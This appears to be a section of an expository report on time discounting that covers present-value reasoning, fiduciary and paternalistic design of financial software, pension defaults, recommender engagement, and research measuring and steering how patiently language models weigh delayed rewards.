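The argument is different if the choice is between $100 today and $130 in a year, because money, unlike enjoyment, can be moved from one year to another. If the woman can borrow and save as much as she likes at 5 percent, she should take the $130 however impatient she is. Even if she cares only about today, she can borrow $130/1.05, or about $124, spend it immediately and repay the loan when the $130 arrives. That is about $24 more than the early payment would give her.

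More generally, a stream of certain payments m₀, m₁, m₂ and so on, with a market rate r, has a present value of

m₀ + m₁/(1 + r) + m₂/(1 + r)² + …

The stream with the highest present value lets her afford any spending pattern the others allow, with money left over. The program should therefore use r to choose between payment streams, and use her own discount function only to decide when she spends the money.

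People don't always choose this way, even with large sums. Cohen and colleagues describe a study by Warner and Pleeter of more than 65,000 people leaving the US military, who could take a lump sum or annual payments. The annual payments were worth more at any discount rate below about 17 to 20 percent, but about half of the officers and 90 percent of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum. Some may have done so because the annual payments required them to stay in a reserve role. For others, a program that compared present values at a normal market rate would have recommended the annual payments.

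The rule fails when borrowing is expensive or impossible. Suppose the woman can save at 4 percent but can borrow only at 36 percent. If she needs money today, she can borrow only about $96 against the $130, so the $100 is better. If she doesn't need it until next year, saving the $100 gives her $104, so the $130 is better. The better payment depends on when she wants to spend the money, so the program has to consider her bills, her savings and how she values spending at each date. If she could borrow at any rate below 30 percent, the $130 would be better in both cases.

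A person who is short of cash won't necessarily spend a payment on the day it arrives. Cohen and colleagues describe a student who can't borrow but expects a much higher income after graduating in two years. Under standard theory, she would spread an extra $100 over those two years, at about 15 cents a day. So the program still needs to plan a person's spending as a whole, with a limit on borrowing. It should also update its rates and limits. In the early-1970s survey data that Krupka and Stephens studied, the returns that people demanded for waiting rose by 35 percentage points, which they attribute more to inflation and changing finances than to changing tastes.

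Present bias creates another exception, because the ranking assumes that she will use the extra money well. Beshears and co-workers, whom Cohen and colleagues cite, found that some people put money into an account that restricted withdrawals and paid 21 percent interest, although an unrestricted account paid 22 percent. The restricted account had the lower present value, but the restriction may be worth more than the extra interest to someone who expects to spend whatever she can reach. The participants were allocating $100 from the experimenters and might have been less willing to lock up their own savings. A program can rank the payments at market rates, then ask her how accessible she wants the money to be.

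### Fiduciary duties and extra patience

The law already has rules for people who make decisions on someone else's behalf. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, a lawyer or an investment adviser, owes a client duties of loyalty and care. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) considers how designers could build software that meets these duties when its operator owes them. It explains that the duties exist because the fiduciary has power over the client, and because no contract can specify in advance everything the fiduciary should do.

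Benthall and Shekman's procedure starts with the setting and the people the system serves. The designer then assesses those people's interests, combines them if there are several people, and makes sure that the system serves them with loyalty and care. The assessment includes asking whether the system discounts future rewards, and by how much. Benthall and Shekman stress that the law is unsettled and that following the procedure wouldn't guarantee compliance.

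Loyalty can mean obeying the client's directions or serving her best interests, which leaves the fiduciary more discretion. Benthall and Shekman prefer the second for complex software, because users can't foresee everything their instructions will do. In the example of the 100 and the 130, obeying her on the day means taking the 100. The duty to serve her best interests doesn't settle the choice by itself, because people disagree about which valuation represents those interests.

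Benthall and Shekman tentatively suggest that a system could learn a person's rewards while assuming one level of patience, then assume more patience when it uses those rewards to make recommendations. They compare this to an investment adviser who encourages a client to consider the long-term effects of her decisions. They also cite an argument by Puaschunder that a fiduciary may have a duty to correct a client's inconsistency, or even to be more patient than she is.

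The proposal works only if the system uses the right discount function to learn the rewards, since even small errors in discounting can distort its estimates. Suppose she takes the 100 and the system has no data on how much she would enjoy the later reward. If it wrongly sets β to 1, it infers that the later reward is worth less than 100/0.95, or about 105 units, to her. Raising δ to 0.98 would then hardly change its advice. With the correct β of 0.7, the same choice is consistent with any later reward up to about 150 units, so the system would need more information.

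Correcting inconsistency is also different from adding patience. When the program sets β to 1 and waits for the 130, it follows a preference she had a year earlier. Suppose the later reward is only 104 units. With β = 1 and δ = 0.95, it is worth 98.8, so she should take the 100. Raising δ to 0.98 makes it worth 101.9, so a program using that value would wait. But she prefers the 100 on the day, and she also preferred it a year earlier, by 66.5 to 65.7. The program would overrule every choice she would make up to that point, which is much harder to defend as serving her interests.

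Better measurement doesn't remove the main objection to paternalism, because a program may have an exact measure of how a person discounts and still have no authority to make her more patient. Bernheim and Rangel leave room for paternalism when most of a person's choices are unreliable, as with severe dementia or very young children, but an ordinary β of 0.7 is far less extreme. Even in those cases, they suggest relying on the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound.

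Legal standards don't fully answer the objection either. Trustees must invest as a prudent investor would, so they don't have to estimate each client's tastes. A similar rule could set a normal level of patience for planning software. It would protect users from designers who profit from their impatience, but as Benthall and Shekman note, such standards can ignore real differences between people. Someone with a short life expectancy, for instance, may have good reasons to spend sooner than a standard plan allows.

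The program could still recommend more patience and explain why, leaving the decision to her. But her later approval wouldn't be strong evidence that the recommendation was right. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak. She might be glad she waited, but she might have been just as glad if she had taken the 100. A designer who counts satisfied users as proof of good advice could therefore justify recommending almost any level of patience.

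### Reversible defaults and confirmation periods

When the program is unsure which standard to follow, it can favor actions she can undo. Benthall and Shekman give the example of an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident. The provider carries out the instruction but limits the damage if it was a mistake.

In the example, waiting is the better default if the 100 remains available for a while, because she can still change her mind. Once she has enjoyed the 100, she can't exchange it for the 130. If the offer expires today, waiting is just as final as accepting, so the program has to ask her or rely on an earlier instruction. In practice, she can reverse a default only if she knows about it and can change it without much effort.

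Another safeguard is a confirmation period, but its effect depends on when she makes the final decision. Suppose her present bias applies only to rewards she can have today. She asks for the 100, and the program makes her confirm the request tomorrow, just before it delivers. Tomorrow the 100 will again be immediate, so she will again compare 100 with about 86.5 and confirm. If her decision today determines what she receives tomorrow, β applies to both rewards. The 100 is then worth about 70 to her and the 130 still about 86.5, so she chooses the 130.

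A second confirmation can still catch slips, passing moods and fraudulent requests. To counter present bias, the delay has to come between the person's last decision and the reward. The necessary length depends on how long "the present" lasts for her, and evidence that it may last only hours suggests a day could be enough for some choices. The delay should be shorter when waiting could do serious harm, such as when she needs the money for medicine rather than a holiday.

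### Who may override an earlier instruction

Suppose that in January the woman tells the program not to release her savings before December, and in June she asks for the money. If the program always follows the latest instruction, the January one can't protect her from temptation, but if it always follows the earlier one, she can't respond to a lost job or an illness. The request alone doesn't show whether she has learned something new or is only more impatient.

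She can reduce this problem by setting the terms of an override when she gives the instruction. She might allow immediate withdrawals for rent and medical bills and require a week's notice for anything else. The notice period lets her change her plans for good reasons but makes it harder to act on a brief impulse. The restriction should have an end date so it doesn't bind her indefinitely to a view she no longer holds.

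She should also be able to cancel a new restriction for a few days after she creates it, because people don't always think their commitments through. The gym members who accepted contracts both to exercise more and to exercise less may be an example. Someone who locks away all her savings on New Year's Day may need protection from that decision as much as from a later urge to spend.

An override by anyone else needs a stronger justification. A bank that earns more when deposits stay shouldn't decide whether her reason for a withdrawal is good enough. If she wants another person to judge exceptions, she can name a relative or an independent adviser in advance. The program may delay a request under rules she has accepted, but it shouldn't extend the restriction because its model predicts she will regret the withdrawal.

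Benthall and Shekman note that a fiduciary's duty to disclose relevant facts gives the client a chance to contest an action. If the program refuses or delays her request in June, it should therefore show her the January instruction, explain which rule it is applying, and tell her when and how she can get the money. If she never gave that instruction, the program can advise her to wait, but it should release the money when she asks.

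## Automated systems that decide or advise over time

Many people already let automatic rules or software choose between sooner and later outcomes for them, but few of these systems measure how a user discounts the future. Savings plans and investment software mostly apply the same rule to everyone who gives similar answers on a form. Language models have a default way of weighing sooner against later outcomes, which nobody chose for the user.

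### Retirement saving

A workplace pension with automatic enrolment takes contributions from an employee's pay unless she opts out. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied one US company's plan in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001). Of the employees hired after the company introduced automatic enrolment, 86 percent took part, compared with 49 percent of those hired the year before. Most of the new participants kept the default contribution of 3 percent of pay, including some who would probably have chosen a higher rate themselves.

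In Save More Tomorrow, a plan designed by Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, employees are invited to commit part of their future pay rises to saving. The plan makes use of present bias without measuring anyone's discounting. Suppose a dollar gives a woman 1 unit of utility if she spends it and 1.2 units in retirement if she saves it, and that β = 0.7 and δ = 1. Saving from today's pay means giving up 1 unit for a benefit she values at 0.84, so she refuses. Saving from next year's rise means giving up something she values today at only 0.7 units for the same 0.84, so she agrees. When the rise comes she would rather spend it, but leaving the plan takes some effort, which she may also put off, so her staying doesn't prove that she still agrees with the plan.

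Thaler and Benartzi (2004) describe the first company to use the Save More Tomorrow plan. An adviser recommended that employees start saving more immediately, and offered the plan to those who declined. Of these, 78 percent joined, and their average contribution rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay over 40 months. The average for employees who accepted the immediate increase rose from 4.4 to 8.8 percent. Employees chose which group they were in, so the plan may not explain the whole difference.

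Long-run effects are much smaller. *Smaller than We Thought?* (James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues, 2024) estimates from nine US plans that automatic enrolment raises saving by 0.6 percent of income in the long run, and automatic escalation by 0.3 percent. Employees often change jobs and withdraw their balances when they leave. When escalation was the default, only 40 percent accepted the first increase. At the company Thaler and Benartzi studied, 80 percent of the employees who had chosen escalation kept it through four pay rises. Asking for agreement in advance may therefore matter as much as the automatic increase.

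### Automated investment advice

Automated investment advisers typically ask a client when she will need her money and how much risk she can accept. Rules on suitable advice encourage this. European rules, for example, require advisers to find out how long a client wishes to hold an investment, what risks she prefers and what the money is for. These answers don't determine her discount function, because two people who both plan to retire in 30 years may differ greatly in how much they would give up now for a better retirement.

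This omission may hardly affect the choice of investments. In Robert Merton's standard model, a client whose utility is a power of her spending puts a fraction

(μ − r)/(γσ²)

of her wealth into shares. Here μ − r is the extra return she expects from shares, σ is their volatility and γ is her aversion to risk. With an extra return of 4 percent, a volatility of 18 percent and γ = 3, she should hold 41 percent in shares, whatever her δ. Jesús Marín-Solano and Jorge Navas (2010), in *Consumption and Portfolio Rules for Time-Inconsistent Investors*, show that the discount function also drops out for naive and sophisticated clients with this kind of utility, though not with every other kind. It still affects how much they should save and spend each year, which a portfolio questionnaire leaves open.

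Models of advice also deal with clients whose attitude to risk changes. In *Personalized Robo-Advising* (2022), Agostino Capponi, Sveinn Ólafsson and Thaleia Zariphopoulou model software that repeatedly asks a client about her risk tolerance. Frequent questions keep the software's estimate current, but her answers also reflect passing fears after a market fall. They argue that returns improve if the software counters her tendency to sell shares in a downturn. As with present bias, the adviser has to decide how much weight to give what she wants at that moment.

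### Recommender systems

A recommender system chooses the next video, post or song for a user, and its operator often judges it by how long she stays. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan explain how this measure can mislead. In their model, the operator sees only how much the user consumes. An impulsive part of her sometimes continues to the next item without weighing it up. When the impulse is absent, a reflective part compares the next item with other uses of her time.

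In a simplified version, the first five items are worth 3 units each to her on reflection, later ones are worth nothing, and the time each item takes is worth 1 unit elsewhere. She would like to stop after the fifth. But each item from the fifth onwards has a chance p of drawing her into another, so she views p/(1 − p) extra items on average.

| Feed | Chance that an item draws her on | Worthwhile items | Average items viewed | Net value to her |
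|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| More compulsive | 90% | 5 | 14 | 1 |
| More worthwhile | 50% | 13 | 14 | 25 |

An operator who measured only viewing would rate the second and third feeds equally, although the second leaves the user worse off than the original feed did. If p rose to 95 percent, she would view 24 items and lose 9 units. If she foresaw this, she would stop opening the app, so a feed can raise engagement for a while and then cause users to leave.

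Experiments with users support parts of this account, although they weren't designed to test it. In *Digital Addiction*, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) let people limit their future screen time, and many used the limits to cut their use substantially. Using their own model, they attribute 31 percent of social media use to self-control problems. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's engagement-based ranking algorithm and found that users didn't prefer the political posts it selected to those in a chronological feed. Neither result gives the chance that an item draws someone on, which an operator would need to estimate to use the model in this account.

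The model also takes the user's considered values as given. Kanwal and Tran argue that recommendations help form those values, and give the example of a casual listener whom YouTube turns into an obsessed fan over a weekend. Her approval afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the platform served her well.

### How patient language models are by default

Language models can answer the same questions about delayed payments that experimenters ask people, but what the answers measure depends on the wording. When a model is asked which payment it would prefer, its answer shows only a tendency in its output, since it will never spend the money. Asking it to choose for a user shows how patiently it would act for someone who hasn't told it what she wants.

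Language models from 2023 and 2024 appeared to discount delayed rewards steeply. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) tested nine models on choices between up to $1,000 immediately and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. Only three passed a basic test of consistency, and all three discounted more steeply than the people in an earlier experiment. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) cites another study that found the same for GPT-4.

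Later studies mostly found the opposite. *Artificial Finance* (Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok, 2025) compared seven models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with survey respondents in 53 countries, and found the models more patient than the respondents in almost every country. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models given the Monetary Choice Questionnaire had values of k below 0.005 a day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those values, $100 in 30 days is worth at least $87 today to the models and about $72 to the people.

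The studies used different models, questions and human comparison groups, so they don't measure a trend. But a designer can no longer assume that a language model will be more impatient than its user. A model can also do harm by being too patient, for example by waiting a month for $105 instead of taking $100 now when the user's rent is due tomorrow.

### Exponential, hyperbolic or neither

*Utility Engineering* (2025) compares how well exponential and hyperbolic curves fit the choices of language models. The models chose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after various numbers of months, and the researchers estimated the later sum that each model valued as much as the $1,000. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential fitted them poorly. Across several models, the hyperbola fitted the larger ones better.

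Models learn from text written by people, so human-like answers aren't surprising. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) found signs of all 30 biases it tested in at least some of 20 models. But a hyperbolic fit doesn't show that GPT-4o would reverse a plan, because the earlier payment was always immediate and errors alone could produce the curve, as they could with people.

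Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok's data suggest a different shape. They asked what sum in one year, and what sum in ten years, would be as attractive as $100 now. The table shows the median answers, along with the ten-year sums that two curves predict from the one-year answer.

| | One year | Ten years | Hyperbolic prediction | Exponential prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries and models together | $200 | $1,000 | $1,100 | $102,400 |
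| Models only | $105 | $259 | $150 | $163 |

The first row, which mostly reflects people, is close to a hyperbola. The models' ten-year answer is higher than either curve predicts, so their discount rate seems to rise with the delay. The models may have been calculating compound interest, with a different rate for each question. At 5 percent, $100 grows to $105 in one year, and at 10 percent it grows to $259 in ten years.

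This also casts doubt on how Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok interpret some of their estimates. They report a δ above 1 for four models, which would mean valuing later benefits more than earlier ones. Under their formula, a δ above 1 requires a smaller sum after ten years than after one. But every model's median answer was $100 to $110 for one year and $150 to $310 for ten. Their median β of 1.13 for Gemini is easier to reconcile with the table, since a low interest rate in the first year would produce a β above 1.

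Some models may have no stable discount curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) estimates how a model's chance of choosing to wait depends on the delay and the reward for waiting. A coherent chooser should wait more often when the reward is larger and less often when the delay is longer. Most of the models did not show this pattern, including several that reason before answering.

*EconEvals* (2025) reports more favourable results. It asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, and to explain their reasoning. It repeated each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, then found the yearly interest rate that best matched each model's choices. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.8, and newer models tended to score higher.

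The two results may differ because *Sparks of Rationality* used a prompt that required the model to pick an option, while *EconEvals* invited it to think the choice through. Explaining a choice probably encourages a model to calculate interest. That may be what a user needs for decisions about money, because market rates are often the right basis for comparing payments. But she can infer little from those calculations about how the model would trade her comfort this year against her health in ten years.

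### Prompts, personas and languages

An assistant should choose more patiently for a user who says she cares a lot about the future. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) tested 12 models by telling them to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then giving them an eight-question choice list with payments of about 20 cents. The discount factors under the two instructions could differ by at most 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to that. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

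The format may explain part of this failure. The models had to return only the number of the question at which they would switch to the later payment. On a list where the earlier payment shrinks, a more patient person switches sooner and so gives a lower number. A model that answers without working through the list could easily get this backwards. Both successful models are designed to reason before they answer.

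Mazyaki and colleagues also gave the models personas. DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini became more patient when playing a finance minister and less patient when playing someone living through a disaster. Telling a model that it lived in Iran, the United States or Europe made no difference for any of the 12 models. That is arguably a good result, since nationality is a poor predictor of one person's discounting.

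Small changes in the task also affect how patient a model is. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had models reason step by step, a model with 4 billion parameters became less patient and one with 8 billion became more patient. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports that models, like people, are more patient when the sums are larger. Models' implied discount factors also seem less stable in sequential problems, such as a job search in which the model accepts or rejects one offer at a time. Most real plans are sequential, so an assistant may be less consistent in use than its answers to single questions suggest.

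Language may also affect discounting. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) explains that a Japanese speaker can use the same verb form for shopping now and shopping tomorrow, while English usually marks the difference. Speakers of languages like English tend to discount the future more, though this could reflect culture rather than grammar. Early GPT models showed some sign of the same pattern. If current assistants do too, a bilingual user could get more patient advice in one of her languages than in the other, and she could notice this only by asking in both.

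An unstable assistant can also lose its user money. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that if a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, a trading partner can lead it through a cycle of trades and profit at the user's expense. A user who does not specify the trade-off lets the model make such choices.

### What happens inside a model

Instructions may fail to control a model's patience, so researchers have looked for ways to adjust it by changing the model's internal computations. Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. The model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. A simple classifier trained on the numbers from layer 26 could tell short-term from long-term preferences with 99.2 percent accuracy.

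A signal that researchers can read inside a model may not affect its choice, so the researchers copied internal values from a run with one time horizon into a run with another and checked whether the choice changed. This test and three other methods all pointed to layers 17 to 35. In those layers, time horizons from seconds to centuries formed ordered clusters. Where the user's message ends and the reply begins, this graded information was reduced to a preference for either the short or the long term.

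The researchers also shifted the model's preference by adding a fixed set of numbers at layer 22, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. A slightly stronger adjustment made the text worse. They call this evidence suggestive, and the method is far from setting a chosen k or β, because it moves the model towards "long-term" in general.

Adjusting a model's patience might change its other behaviour. The same layers also carry information about how reliable a chain of reasoning is. Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, report that attitudes to risk and to time are linked inside models. An operator who made an investment assistant more patient would need to check whether it had also become more willing to take risks.

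### Applying a user's preferences

An assistant's own default matters less if the assistant can follow a preference the user states. *EconEvals* tests this directly by telling models that the user wants decisions consistent with a particular yearly interest rate, from 1 to 20 percent, and offering sums close to the point of indifference. At 8 percent, for example, $100 now is worth as much as $108.33 in a year, so the model should take the $100 over $107 or $108 in a year but wait for $109 or $110. All 15 models given this test chose correctly at least 90 percent of the time.

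This is good evidence that models can apply an exponential discount function when given the rate. But few users know their own rate, and the test didn't cover hyperbolic discounting or the harder task of planning around a user's present bias.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran a simpler test of whether models choose money that will arrive in time. They offered models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and set a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B still chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options, even though its layers contained clear information about time horizons. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones were right at least 95 percent of the time, among them the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5.4. The smaller Claude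 models seemed to rely on a crude rule that failed at longer horizons. A developer who chooses a small model to save money should therefore test whether it chooses options that meet a deadline before considering its discount function.

### Handing the choice to an assistant

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had people delegate choices between earlier and later rewards to an AI system and then receive what it chose. The closest evidence is about what people expect an AI system to choose. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 Americans how much they would need to receive in 60 days to give up 150 tokens, worth 15 cents, in 30 days. Participants then predicted what GPT-4o would answer on a user's behalf and earned a bonus if they came within 10 percent. They did the same for problems about risk, generosity and strategy.

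In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also tended to expect the model to answer as they had. Those with more experience of AI did not predict better. GPT-4o had to answer without reasoning first, so newer assistants may be closer to what people expect, but He and colleagues think people will still tend to project their own preferences.

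They use a model of delegation to show why this matters. Suppose a woman's ideal answer is 10 tokens above average, and her loss from any other answer is the square of its distance from her ideal. The assistant gives everyone the average answer, so she loses 100 units if she delegates. Working out the answer herself takes effort equivalent to a loss of 50 units, and guessing would be worse than either, so she should work it out. But if she expects the assistant to move halfway from the average to her ideal, she predicts a loss of only 25 units and delegates. Someone with the same expectation whose ideal is 20 tokens above average predicts a loss of 100 units, does the work, and loses only 50 units, half as much as she does.

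Improving the assistant can make a user worse off. Suppose the loss is the square of the error, and an average user underestimates the assistant's error by half. If the error is 20 tokens, he expects to lose 100 by delegating, so he decides for himself and loses 50. If an update reduces the error to 12 tokens, he expects to lose 36 and delegates, but actually loses 144. An assistant could prevent both mistakes by showing users a few of the choices it would make before they hand over control.

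Using an assistant may also change how patient people are. Mazyaki and colleagues cite Li and Yin (2024), who found that AI makes people more impatient in their decisions. A delegation experiment would therefore have to measure discounting before and after people used the system.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) offers a design that researchers could adapt to study delayed rewards. Participants chose between lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent, and then decided whether to give the agent their instructions or their past choices. The researchers scored the agent against further choices that the participants made themselves. With delayed rewards, a participant's plan might differ from her choice on the day, so the experimenters would have to record both and ask her beforehand which one the agent should follow.
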